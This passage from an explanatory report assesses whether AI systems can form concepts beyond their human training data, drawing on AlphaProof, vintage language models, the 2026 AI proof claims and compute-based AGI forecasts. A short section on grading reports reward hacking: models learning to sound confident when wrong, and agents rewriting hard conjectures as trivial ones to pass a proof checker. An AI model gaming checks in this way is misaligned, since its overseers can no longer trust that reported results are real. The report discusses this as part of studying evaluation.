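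AlphaProof avoids most of this problem by writing its proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Its developers had a language model translate about a million ordinary mathematics problems into a much larger number of formal statements. Some translations changed a problem's meaning, but AlphaProof could still learn by trying to prove or disprove the altered statement. A network suggested the next steps of a proof, a search similar to AlphaZero's explored them, and Lean checked the result. AlphaProof then trained on the successful proofs, which made its next search more effective.

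At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including the hardest, which only five contestants solved. For a difficult problem, it generated many variations and trained on them before returning to the original. Another program solved the geometry problem, but neither solved the two combinatorics problems. Together they scored 28 of 42 points, one short of a gold medal. But people had to translate the problems into Lean, and some solutions took up to three days, while contestants had nine hours in total.

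Unlike AlphaGo Zero, which started from nothing, AlphaProof relied on people for its starting proofs, its problems and the definitions in Lean's library. But it shows that a system can learn to solve problems without human solutions to them, provided it can check its own answers. The next section discusses the new mathematical results that frontier models have since produced, some with Lean proofs.

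### Where nobody has a cheap check

No program can determine whether a novel is moving or a housing policy is wise. Developers can have another AI model grade such tasks, as Xiaomi did for some of its RL, and perhaps give it a checklist of what good work should contain. This can work quite well because judging is often easier than doing. Many people can recognize a good joke that they couldn't have written, so a model might learn to write better than its grader can.

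Training also rewards behavior that the grader scores highly by mistake. If a grader gives confident answers high scores even when they are wrong, the model will learn to sound confident. Genewein and colleagues explain that automatic evaluations mostly cover behavior that their designers anticipated, while a system under strong pressure to score well may find behavior they did not anticipate. The agents mentioned earlier rewrote hard conjectures as trivial ones even though they were working with a proof checker.

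Evaluation becomes harder still once a system is better than people. Experts who reject an AI's plan for pension reform may be wrong, and the plan's results could take decades to appear. Developers would need many thousands of such judgments to train a model. Even a laboratory that tested 1,000 new materials a day would need about 270 years to test a hundred million, the number of proofs that AlphaProof generated.

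Competition is one way to evaluate superhuman systems without human judges. If one AI attacks a computer network and another defends it, each tests the other however skilled they become. Genewein and colleagues also suggest having some systems set problems for others to solve, and measuring how well systems compress data, which amounts to measuring how well they predict it. Progress on real scientific problems would be a more general test, but the feedback is infrequent and noisy. They say that measuring general superhuman intelligence with a practical set of tests is still an open problem, and warn that AI progress could stall without a solution.

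Developers might not need a way to check answers in every kind of work if training on mathematics and programming improved reasoning in general. The evidence for this is limited. The NVIDIA model improved in several fields, but it had been trained in all of them. DAPO-Qwen-32B was trained only on mathematics problems with whole-number answers and did not improve on Minerva, which suggests that gains from such training may not carry over even to physics problems.

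## Whether AI systems can form concepts that people did not have

A checker can test whether a system has solved a problem, but someone first has to state the problem using existing concepts. The abstraction barrier, if real, would matter when those concepts aren't enough.

In the 1840s Uranus was straying from the path that Newton's theory predicted. Urbain Le Verrier calculated where an unseen planet would have to be to pull it off course, and in 1846 astronomers found Neptune close to that spot. He later tried to explain the drift in Mercury's orbit in the same way, but the planet he predicted, Vulcan, doesn't exist. Einstein finally explained the drift in 1915 by describing gravity as the curvature of space and time.

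Le Verrier used known concepts to solve an open problem about Uranus, whereas Einstein introduced a new basic concept. Finding a new method falls somewhere between the two. In 1801, for example, Carl Friedrich Gauss devised a way to compute an orbit from a few weeks of observations. His method relied on Newton's physics, and astronomers used it to find the dwarf planet Ceres after losing track of it.

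It is often hard to say when a method becomes a concept, especially in mathematics, because mathematicians can define any new idea in old terms. A group, for instance, is a set with an operation obeying a few rules that a mathematician in 1750 could have understood. Groups matter because they turned out to explain the solutions of equations, the shapes of crystals and the behavior of particles. Whether an AI's idea counts as a new basic concept will therefore depend largely on what others can do with it, which may take years to find out.

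### The 1911 test

In February 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed training an AI system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and testing whether it could derive general relativity by itself, as Einstein did in 1915, according to Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*. He said that a system that could do this would be AGI. This standard for AGI is far higher than matching the median person.

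The date is a good choice. By 1911 physicists had special relativity, and Hermann Minkowski had joined space and time into a single geometry. Gregorio Ricci and Tullio Levi-Civita had published the mathematics of curved spaces, and Le Verrier had reported the drift in Mercury's orbit half a century earlier. Missing evidence would therefore be an unlikely explanation if a system failed.

But Einstein had already published part of the answer. In 1907 he argued that gravity and acceleration have the same local effects, so a person in a falling elevator feels weightless. In 1911 he used this idea to predict that the Sun would bend starlight. Ending the library in 1906 would exclude both papers, but it would also exclude Minkowski's geometry and make the test much harder. The cutoff date therefore largely determines how big a step the system has to take.

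The bending of starlight also offers a way to check whether a system has got past Einstein's 1911 paper. General relativity predicts that light grazing the Sun turns through an angle of

4GM/(c²R) ≈ 1.75 arcseconds

where M and R are the Sun's mass and radius, G is the gravitational constant and c is the speed of light. The 1911 argument gives only half as much. Astronomers didn't measure the effect until 1919, so a system that derived the full value couldn't have copied it from its library or adjusted its theory to fit.

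A fuller version of this "Einstein Test" would let the system ask for evidence. A committee would choose a past breakthrough without telling the developers in advance which one, and check that the training data contained nothing later. Experts would act as research assistants. If the system requested an experiment that the instruments of the time allowed, they would supply the result. They would refuse impossible requests, and the system would have to find another way. Its answer would pass if it was mathematically equivalent to the historical theory, or better.

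Even the opening question needs careful wording, because it can give away part of the answer. For example, asking a system with a library from 1904 to explain "time dilation" would reveal that time can run at different rates, which is a large part of what Einstein had to discover.

### Language models from before 1931

The closest things to such a system are vintage language models, which learn only from text written before a chosen date. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a 13-billion-parameter model, the largest vintage model they knew of. They trained it on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, including newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions.

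Talkie's developers propose asking it for inventions and discoveries from after its training cutoff, such as Igor Sikorsky's 1935 helicopter patent and Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers, but they haven't reported a result. They have tested whether models with no knowledge of digital computers can learn to program. They gave each model a few short Python programs as examples, then allowed it 100 attempts at each new problem.

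Vintage models did far worse than models trained on the web, though they improved slowly with size. All their correct programs were either one line long or small changes to an example. In the best case, a model was given a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and it wrote the decoding function by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. Levine and colleagues think this suggests some grasp of inverse functions. The result is impressive for a model trained on text up to 1930, but the prompt supplied the concepts it needed, so it achieved much less than coming up with the ideas in Turing's paper would require.

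If talkie failed to invent the helicopter, that would be weak evidence about the limits of vintage text, because talkie is a small model. Xiaomi's larger model has nearly 80 times as many parameters and learned from more than 100 times as much data. Old text is also hard to use, because scanning software turns a page of *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz* into near-gibberish. In controlled experiments, a model trained on raw scans learned only 30% as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions, and simple cleaning raised this to 70%. Levine and colleagues also trained a modern model with the same design and amount of computation as talkie, but on text from the web. It beat talkie on standard tests, and removing questions that made no sense in 1930 only halved the gap, but nobody would expect even this model to come up with a theory like relativity.

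A success would also be hard to interpret. The researchers filtered out documents that seemed too modern, but talkie can still give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. If those details came from misdated books, the training data could also include books that discuss Turing.

Modern knowledge can also enter a model after pretraining. To teach talkie to hold a conversation, Levine and colleagues first trained it on etiquette manuals, cookbooks and other old reference works. They then used Claude Sonnet 4.6, a modern model, to judge its answers, and trained it further on conversations with Claude Opus 4.6. After this kind of training, an earlier version wrote in listicles, which were not common in the 1920s. A judge trained on modern physics could just as easily reward answers that resemble it, without anyone intending it to.

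Prompts can also subtly help a model reach a new concept. Michael Hla trained GPT-1900 on text from before 1900 to see whether it could arrive at relativity and quantum theory. Suppose a tester tells such a model that dim ultraviolet light can knock electrons out of a metal while bright red light can't, and asks why. If the model answers that light comes in packets of energy, that is remarkable, but the tester has already picked out the experiment that points to the answer. A physicist in 1900 had to work out which of hundreds of unexplained results mattered.

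A tester who picks one puzzle out of 500 supplies about 9 bits of information. If the tester also picks the best of 1,000 answers, that choice supplies up to 10 more bits. Together, the two choices are equivalent to picking one idea out of 500,000.

A decisive test would need to start with a much better model. Levine and colleagues estimate that they can collect well over a trillion tokens of old text, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT, which is weak by current standards. Developers might be able to strengthen it by reinforcement learning on mathematics of the period, because a proof checker can grade proofs without giving the model later knowledge, but they would have to avoid problems that hint at later discoveries.

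Developers would also have to fix the prompts, the number of attempts and the scoring before seeing any answers. The graders should read wrong theories mixed in with the model's, without knowing which were which. To measure the effect of leaks, developers could add a few modern pages to the training data of a second copy and see how much that copy improved. One success could still be luck, so the test would need several discoveries, preferably with numerical predictions like the 1.75 arcseconds. Nobody has run anything like this test yet.

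### Open problems that AI systems have solved

Systems trained on everything up to the present can't rediscover relativity, which is already in their training data, but they can work on unsolved problems. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, uses language models to propose changes to a computer program. It automatically runs and scores each version, then uses the best ones as starting points for more changes.

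AlphaEvolve's best-known result concerns multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. The schoolbook method needs 64 multiplications for two 4×4 matrices. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2×2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, and applying it twice gives 7 × 7 = 49 for the 4×4 case. AlphaEvolve found a method that needs 48 and works when the entries are complex numbers. Anyone can confirm it by multiplying out the formulas. On a set of more than 50 open mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known answer about 75% of the time and improved on it about 20% of the time. These solutions used known concepts, since Strassen had already shown what kind of method to look for and people wrote the programs that scored AlphaEvolve's attempts.

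Sometimes a problem described as open has already been solved. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists them, replied that "open" on the site meant only that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found the solutions in published papers.

Much bigger claims followed in the autumn of 2026. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each worth $1 million from the Clay Mathematics Institute, is to determine whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down. In September, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a proof that it can. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported that about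 10,000 agents using an unreleased model had worked on it. They took 88 hours and, according to *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026), sent 2.7 million messages.

The proof covers a fluid under an external force that the agents designed for the proof. Clay's rules allow such a force, but Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, considers this case far more questionable than that of a fluid with no external force.

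OpenAI published the argument as a 166-page paper and as code in Lean, the language that AlphaProof uses. The code compiled, and most mathematicians interviewed for NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) took the proof to be correct. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge then compared the two versions. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026), they report that the Lean code often assumes more than the paper does about how certain functions behave. In at least one lemma it therefore proves a weaker statement, so the Lean check doesn't guarantee that the paper is right. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), Hansen still thinks the code contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. The code may therefore contain a correct proof,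 but mathematicians can barely read it, and they can't yet rely on the paper.

It is unclear how original the model's solution was. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had been working on the problem with AI tools for almost a year, and had a breakthrough on August 15. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) quotes Buckmaster's account that OpenAI began its own attempt after hearing of their work and used a similar approach. Buckmaster asked whether the model had trained on drafts he had entered into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and says he got no answer. OpenAI has denied using the pair's prompts or proofs. The same leakage problem arose with talkie. If the drafts did reach the model, its solution is weak evidence of originality. Otherwise, the model solved a famous open problem, but by a route that people had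 also found.

Most of OpenAI's later results came from a much simpler setup. On October 6 the company released 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that the model had tried about 4,000 problems, and that nearly every result came from one agent answering one prompt, using an average of about three hours' worth of ChatGPT Pro thinking. A person can supply little of the strategy in a single prompt, so these results are better evidence about the model itself. In Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*, Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University says that a person who had proved the release's main result on the Riemann hypothesis would get "an instant Fields Medal", which suggests the work was more than routine. But many of the manuscripts still need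 checking, since OpenAI released Lean proofs for only some of them.

### A proof that finishes what people started

The Yang–Mills equations underlie the modern theory of subatomic forces. Solving the Millennium problem about them requires proving that the theory exists as consistent mathematics and that it has a "mass gap", meaning that its lightest particle has some mass. OpenAI claimed on October 26 that its model had proved the first of these.

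Five physicists reviewed the claim. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) say that a computer can settle whether a formal proof is valid, so the hard question is whether the proof establishes the announced theorem. At first, the formal theorem was slightly too weak to show that the model had constructed Yang–Mills theory. The reviewers wrote stronger tests, which OpenAI's submission passed. They also found that OpenAI hadn't properly credited the earlier work that the construction relies on.

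That earlier work was substantial. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, the proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Edward Witten, who helped write the official problem, thinks that "ten Balabans" would have finished the job by the 1990s. He knows of no comparable earlier work on the mass gap and guesses that a proof of it is far off. In *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, Peter Woit of Columbia University denies that OpenAI has solved even half of the Millennium problem and finds few of the new ideas the subject needs in the released material.

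Witten's remark matters more here than the dispute over whether this counts as half the problem. A million-line formal proof that follows an approach a person laid out forty years ago is a great feat of stamina and good evidence for the view that many tireless workers can achieve what no individual has time for, but it is poor evidence that AI can form new concepts. In HeadTopics' *Leading Physicists Reject OpenAI's Yang-Mills Claim*, Vishnu Jejjala of the University of the Witwatersrand makes the related point that the model had a known theory, an existing strategy and a computer to check each line, while a physicist trying to reconcile gravity with quantum mechanics first has to choose the right principles.

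### The Riemann hypothesis and the case for a new method

The strongest candidate for an AI system forming new concepts is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how the prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge announced it on November 20, after about six weeks of work with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. He released it as 17 million lines of Lean, far more than anyone could read.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is better verified than the Navier–Stokes result. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the organizations behind Lean and its mathematical library certified both the proof and the statement it proves the day after the announcement. They used several independent checking programs, including two that have been formally proven unable to accept an incorrect argument. Michael Rubinstein of the University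 of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). The Clay Institute will wait at least two years after publication before considering the proof for the prize.

What did Claude contribute? Mathematicians had long ago proved a version of the hypothesis for a simpler number system, in which it limits how many solutions certain equations can have. In 1969 Sergei Stepanov found an elementary way to get such limits. He built a polynomial that is zero at every solution, and zero several times over, as (x − 2)³ is zero three times over at x = 2. A polynomial of degree d has at most d zeros, counting repeats. If it is zero m times over at each of N solutions, then

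N ≤ d/m

So a polynomial of degree 1,000 that is zero ten times over at each solution leaves room for at most 100 solutions.

The argument depends on repeated zeros, which mathematicians detect by differentiating, and there is no obvious way to differentiate a whole number. Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* quotes an announcement in which Alpöge says he was already combining two ideas that had worked on a toy problem, and that he guided Claude to the right setting for the real one. There they used a chain of theta lifts, a known construction that turns one highly symmetric function into another, with each lift standing in for one repetition of a zero. Claude suggested that for a sum over the primes up to X, the chain should have about √X links, or about a thousand when X is a million. Alpöge expects this suggestion alone to astonish other mathematicians,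 and says Claude far outpaced him near the end.

If his account is right, Claude helped find a new method. The method combined ideas people already had, but mathematicians had spent decades looking for a way to make the simpler proof work for whole numbers. According to Mowshowitz, the Fields medalist Terence Tao had said five weeks before the announcement that the problem needed "something beyond current AI". This is hard to reconcile with a strong version of the abstraction barrier, in which systems can only apply methods they have read about.

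It is still unclear whether chains of theta lifts are a new basic concept. They might turn out to be the right way to think about repeated zeros for whole numbers and become a standard tool elsewhere. But a shorter proof might not need them, and Alpöge himself expects others to simplify the argument drastically. If mathematicians reuse the argument's new definitions in proofs of other theorems, that would be an early sign that the concept is basic.

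The division of credit is based mostly on the account of one participant, who works for the company that makes Claude and says he hasn't mastered all of the mathematics involved. The project generated over 250,000 pages, and the records of who suggested what would help others judge his account. Alpöge's timeline also begins with a result that OpenAI announced on October 6, so one company's model may have built on ideas from another's. If so, future systems will learn from a record that includes ideas from AI as well as from people.

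### Claims that are still hard to place

On November 24 OpenAI published a preprint on how fast computers can multiply very large matrices. For an n×n matrix the number of steps grows roughly as n to some power. The schoolbook method gives a power of 3, and repeated use of AlphaEvolve's recipe gives

log 48 / log 4 ≈ 2.79

Researchers had reached about 2.37 by other methods. Fakti's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem* reports that the new paper puts the best possible power at exactly 2.25, and that OpenAI has formalized part of the result in Lean.

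Two outside researchers, Or Zamir and Ryan Williams, noticed that the middle of the argument also implied that any circuit that checks a list of n items for duplicates needs more than a fixed multiple of n logic gates. OpenAI hadn't pointed this out. Nobody had proved such a bound for general circuits and problems of this kind in about 50 years of trying. If the proof is correct, it very probably contains a new method, because the known ones had failed for so long. A separate preprint, which was not peer reviewed, set out the result in December.

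OpenAI and Anthropic have also each claimed faster algorithms for 3-SAT, a standard logic problem. If correct, these algorithms would refute the widely held Exponential Time Hypothesis. In early December, Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* still described these as claims.

Credit is especially hard to trace in laboratory science. In September Anthropic said Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. The New York Times then reported that a group in Copenhagen had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude. Claude may have contributed a useful step, but unless someone can separate that step from what the group already knew, the case isn't good evidence that Claude solved an open problem independently, let alone that it formed a new concept.

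### Learning the rules of an unfamiliar game

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation, is designed to test learning in a way that depends less on what a system has read. It consists of small interactive games without instructions, all of which people can solve. The player has to find out by experiment what each action does, what the goal is and how to reach it.

When the foundation released the benchmark in March 2026, the best frontier model scored about 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% in July. In September the foundation tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses, the programs that connect a model to the games. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's Standard harness, which connects every developer's model in the same way, and 99.9% with a harness that uses features designed by OpenAI to manage what the model keeps in view during a long game.

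Only the lower figure is comparable with other models' scores, but the higher one shows that much of what held Astra back was trouble keeping track of its own experience, which better software could largely fix. Silver and Sutton's complaint that systems don't learn from interaction looks weaker than it did in 2025, at least for learning within a single game.

A person designed each ARC-AGI-3 game and knew its rules. The ARC Prize Foundation also builds the games from ideas that nearly everyone picks up in childhood, such as objects, counting and simple geometry, so that nobody gains an advantage from specialist knowledge. A player who works out that touching a blue square opens a door has learned a new rule made of old concepts. ARC-AGI-3 is therefore a good test of adaptability, and scores rose quickly enough to caution against treating early failures as permanent. But even a perfect score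 would not show that an AI system can form concepts people did not have, because no game requires a concept that its designer lacked.

A more direct experiment would combine these games with the orbit study, in which a model predicted planets almost perfectly without learning the law of gravity. Researchers could build a simulated world governed by a quantity that they know but the system couldn't have read about. It would relate to motion in that world as energy does to motion in ours, but match nothing in a physics textbook. The researchers would let the system experiment there without a time limit, then ask it to write down what it had found and use it to predict situations it had never seen.

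## What the dispute means for forecasts of AGI

In 2023 Barnett and Besiroglu, then at the research group Epoch, estimated how much computation it would take to train a model whose scientific papers an expert couldn't tell from a person's. Their method, the Direct Approach, is the clearest example of an AI forecast that depends on how well a model imitates people. Most other forecasters publish a date without stating what they assume about human data, though some of their dates would change a great deal if learning from that data limited how capable AI could become.

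### How the Direct Approach works

The method starts from the argument that a model must be at least as competent as an expert if nobody can tell their work apart. Suppose a chess grandmaster would need to watch 250 moves, on average, to tell a program from another grandmaster. Few games last that long, so the program must play about as well as a grandmaster.

For text, Barnett and Besiroglu imagine an ideal judge who reads one token at a time and knows exactly how likely a person and the model each are to write it. In the kettle example from the first section, people write "tea" 70% of the time and "coffee" 30%, while a poor model gives each word a probability of 50%. Every "tea" multiplies the odds that a person is writing by 0.7/0.5 = 1.4, and every "coffee" multiplies them by 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. If a person really is writing, the logarithm of the odds rises with each sentence by an average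 of

0.7 ln 1.4 + 0.3 ln 0.6 ≈ 0.082 nats

This is the model's excess loss, the same 0.12 bits as before in different units. A judge who starts with even odds therefore needs roughly

tokens ≈ ln(odds wanted) / excess loss per token

For 90% confidence, the judge needs odds of 9 to 1, and ln 9 is about 2.2. At an excess loss of 0.1 nats per token, that takes 22 tokens, or about one sentence. At 0.001 nats per token, it takes 2,200 tokens, or several pages.

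The Chinchilla scaling law then gives the cost of each improvement. If a developer divides computation between parameters and data in the best way, the excess loss falls in proportion to

1/C^(αβ/(α+β))

where C is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training. The exponent is 0.155 with the original constants and 0.178 with the corrected ones from the first section. This looks like a small difference, but a hundredfold improvement costs 100^(1/0.155), or about 10¹³ times the computation, with the original constants and about 10¹¹ times with the corrected ones.

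| Excess loss per token | Tokens an ideal judge needs | FLOP, original constants | FLOP, corrected constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 nats | 22 | 1 × 10²⁶ | 7 × 10²⁴ |
| 0.01 nats | 220 | 3 × 10³² | 3 × 10³⁰ |
| 0.001 nats | 2,200 | 9 × 10³⁸ | 1 × 10³⁶ |

GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, by a common outside estimate. The correction cuts the compute needed for the hardest target in the table by a factor of about 700, but that target still needs tens of billions of times as much compute as GPT-4 did.

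### Human judges are slower

No real reader knows the exact probability of every token. Barnett and Besiroglu assume that a human judge updates in the same direction as the ideal judge but slower by a constant factor. A judge with a slowdown factor of 50 needs 50 times as many tokens. They get the same result by assuming that the judge notices only one-fiftieth of the evidence.

Staff at Epoch AI guessed a median factor of 53 in an internal poll, with most of the probability between 10 and 290. Barnett and Besiroglu proposed an experiment to measure the factor instead. Volunteers would reveal a text one word at a time and stop when they were 90% sure whether a person or a model wrote it. They would be rewarded for speed and for being right about 90% of the time.

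Liu (2024) got a lower figure in *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test*, using the online game Human or Not?, in which people chatted for two minutes with a stranger or a bot and then guessed which it was. Players saw about 30 to 50 tokens from their partner and guessed right 60% to 70% of the time. Liu converts this to 0.01 to 0.03 nats of evidence per token. An ideal judge would get about 0.14 nats per token from a model trained with as much computation as GPT-4, so Liu puts the factor between 5 and 14. The estimate is rough because the game mixed several chatbots, and developers train chatbots to be helpful as well as to predict text.

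The method also needs a length of text. Epoch AI chose a scientific paper, at about 5,600 tokens, because AI that could do research would probably transform the economy. With a slowdown factor of 53, a model can pass for that long if its excess loss is below

53 × 2.2 / 5,600 ≈ 0.021 nats per token

With the corrected constants, this method implies that reaching the milestone requires about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, or 2,400 times the compute used to train GPT-4. If the slowdown factor is 10 instead, the requirement rises to about 6 × 10³² FLOP, roughly 12,000 times as much. The method puts the milestone further away if people are better at spotting machine-written text.

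### What the method predicted

Epoch AI turned the requirement into dates by projecting how much developers will spend on a training run, how many operations a dollar will buy, and how much more each operation will accomplish as algorithms improve. The projected date for transformative AI is the first year when the product of the three exceeds the requirement. Transformative AI means AI that would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution if people deployed it widely. A system could meet this report's definition of AGI without having had that effect, and a narrower system could conceivably have the effect without being AGI.

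The published page, last updated in March 2024, gives a median date of 2029, a 57% chance by 2030 and a 10% chance of 2084 or later. Epoch AI presented these numbers to illustrate what the trends imply, not as its considered view.

*Now this is forecasting*, an explainer on the Effective Altruism Forum, found a median of 2033 in the interactive version and tested how easily it moved. Requiring a model to fool its judge for ten times as long pushed the median to 2057. Assuming that human judges are only two to five times slower than the ideal pushed it to 2076. In a separate version of the program, correcting the scaling constants, which came from someone else's curve fit, moved the median from 2054 to 2044 and lowered the median requirement from 10³⁶ to 10³⁴ FLOP. Because the forecast shifts so much with its inputs, it is useful mainly for showing which ones matter.

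Liu draws a much more pessimistic conclusion from the same law. With a slowdown factor of ten, Liu calculates that GPT-4's writing could pass as human for about 170 tokens, and that a model whose writing could pass for the length of a 4,000-word paper would need two billion times as much computation. If GPT-4 cost $10 million to train, as Liu assumes, training that model would cost about 200 years of world economic output. Liu infers that the first AGI will not be a scaled-up GPT.

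The corrected constants reduce that cost to about one year of world output if the slowdown factor stays at ten. But they also imply that an ideal judge would find GPT-4 harder to detect, which lowers Liu's estimate of the slowdown factor and raises the cost to about 15 years. Liu's inference may well be right, but the 200-year figure is poor support for it.

### An upper bound that may not hold

A model could do useful research long before its papers became indistinguishable from a scientist's. To pass the test, it also has to reproduce the way scientists hedge, choose whom to cite and make punctuation mistakes. The compute needed to pass is therefore meant as an upper bound on the compute needed for useful research. Epoch AI allowed for this by moving its estimates closer to 10²⁵ FLOP, about the size of the largest training run at the time. It multiplied the number of powers of ten between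 each estimate and 10²⁵ by five-sevenths, so an estimate of 10³² FLOP became 10³⁰.

The bound is less certain than it looks, because the law describes average loss on internet text. Epoch AI acknowledges that research papers may follow a different law. A model could also keep lowering its average loss by getting better at predicting recipes and football reports while improving very little at research.

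New ideas are a bigger problem. Suppose every paper by a real scientist contains a new idea, but only one in 100 of the model's papers does. When an ideal judge finds the new idea in a human paper, the odds that a person wrote it rise by a factor of 100, or 4.6 nats. An ideal judge needs only 2.2 nats to be confident, so a single paper is enough to expose the model. But the human judge in Epoch AI's calculation has a slowdown factor of 53 and needs 53 × 2.2, or about 117 nats. The new idea provides only 4% of that. On these assumptions, a model that hardly ever has a new idea could still pass.

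The slowdown factor can't be the same for every kind of evidence, because a real expert would surely notice a missing idea sooner than an odd pattern of commas. *Review of Epoch’s Scaling transformative autoregressive models* calls the general approach elegant but also objects to the slowdown factor, because judges who knew they were slow could correct for it by updating faster, and people sometimes take evidence to point the wrong way. The review adds that the method assumes language has stable statistics, so that evidence builds up at a steady rate, and that texts reporting discoveries may not fit this assumption.

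The scaling law is too imprecise for the strictest targets. When Besiroglu and colleagues refitted it, the standard error on the loss of an ideal predictor was about 0.03 nats. That is 30 times the excess loss of 0.001 nats at which an ideal judge needs 2,200 tokens, so nobody can say with any confidence what a model that close to the ideal would cost.

### What has happened since 2023

The mathematical results of 2026 are strong evidence that AI systems can do valuable research without closely imitating researchers. One proof is 17 million lines long, so it is clearly not a mathematician's own writing. Genewein and colleagues cite similar examples from software. AI agents translated Bun, a program of about 500,000 lines, into another programming language in under two weeks. AI agents also found nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel and drafted patches for them. These systems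 are easy to tell from people because they do far more work than a person could.

This is what one would expect if the Direct Approach gives an upper bound, at least in fields where a computer can check the work. It is weaker evidence about fields like economics or history, where developers still rely on human examples and ratings for much of a model's training.

Nobody has tested the method's central prediction, because developers stopped building the kind of model it describes. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows tenfold each year. At that rate, 2,400 times GPT-4's computation would have become available in the second half of 2026, about three and a half years after GPT-4's release in March 2023. A slowdown factor of ten would put the date around 2030. But a model that used that computation most efficiently in training would have about 24 trillion parameters, more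 than 20 times as many as Xiaomi's larger model. Developers' preference for smaller models and more reinforcement learning suggests that closer imitation was no longer the cheapest way to make a system more useful.

### When human text runs out

The same model would also need about 330 trillion tokens of text, and there may not be that much. Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI have made the best-known estimates of the supply. In 2022 they expected developers to run out of high-quality text by about 2026. They revised this in 2024, partly because carefully filtered web pages had proved about as useful as books and a model can learn from the same text several times. According to Longterm Wiki, the group later estimated a stock of about 300 trillion tokens, which developers would use up between 2026 and 2032.

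The dataset for Xiaomi's smaller model was about a sixth of that size. Tripling such a dataset twice would take it past the estimate.

How much would the shortage matter? With 300 trillion tokens and unlimited parameters, the corrected Chinchilla formula leaves an excess loss of

2085.43 / (3 × 10¹⁴)^0.3658 ≈ 0.011 nats per token

An ideal judge would then need about 210 tokens to detect the model, and a human judge with a slowdown factor of 53 would need about 11,000, the length of two papers. By this formula, the stock of human text is just about large enough to train a model that can pass as human for the length of a paper, but far too small to train one that can do so for the length of a career. Even the most efficient way to reach an excess of 0.001 nats would use more than 4,000 times the estimated stock.

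A shortage of text is a different problem from a ceiling on what text can teach. More text of the same kind would ease a shortage, and so might other data that a model or its environment generates. Genewein and colleagues think developers may get past the shortage "relatively smoothly" by training on what systems experience in simulations and in the real world. But a developer who solved the shortage with more text could still meet a ceiling, because a million more pottery manuals wouldn't record how wet clay feels, and a larger library from before 1905 wouldn't contain relativity. A developer might also be unable to afford enough data even if there were no ceiling.

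A shortage of human text is easy to confuse with a limit on what human text can teach, because either would mean that larger pretrained models stop improving much. To tell them apart, researchers could check whether training on more text still helps in a subject where good text is plentiful.

### How a ceiling bends a growth curve

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) examines how limits, possibly including training data, affect growth when AI systems help build their successors. Existing data lacks much of what people can't put into words or know only from context, so in his view a very intelligent system might still be unable to learn certain skills.

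In the simplest model, capability A grows at a rate proportional to itself, which gives exponential growth. A ceiling at height K adds a second term:

dA/dt = kA − kA²/K

When A is small compared with K, the second term is negligible. As A approaches K, the two terms cancel and growth stops, which gives an S-shaped curve.

Suppose capability would double every year if it had no ceiling. With a ceiling, growing from 1% to 10% of it would take 3.5 years instead of 3.3, a difference too small to detect in real data. Growing from 90% to 99% would also take 3.5 years, instead of less than two months. Rapid progress up to 2026 is therefore evidence against a ceiling just above the models of 2023, but it is almost no evidence for or against a ceiling far above today's models.

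Ord also describes a limit on speed that depends on the "generation time", his term for how long one cycle of AI systems improving AI systems takes. Suppose each cycle doubles capability, and the first takes 12 months, the second 6, the third 3 and so on. Infinitely many doublings would then fit into two years. But if no cycle can take less than three months, capability reaches eight times its starting level after 21 months and then grows exponentially, at 16-fold a year.

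He finds a floor of this kind particularly likely, because training a model or building a chip factory always takes some time. In the path he sketches, growth is exponential while people do the research, speeds up as AI takes over and generation times fall, becomes exponential again at a faster rate once generation times can fall no further, and finally levels off at a ceiling.

Human data could limit either how capable AI becomes or how fast it improves. If training data lacks some skill and nothing else can supply it, AI's level at that skill is capped. The abstraction barrier, however, might work more like a minimum generation time, because it could slow progress to the pace of experiments without stopping it. A forecaster who treats the barrier as a cap will predict a permanent stop where the hypothesis implies only a delay. Ord doesn't make this comparison, but it follows from his distinction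 between limits on level and limits on speed.

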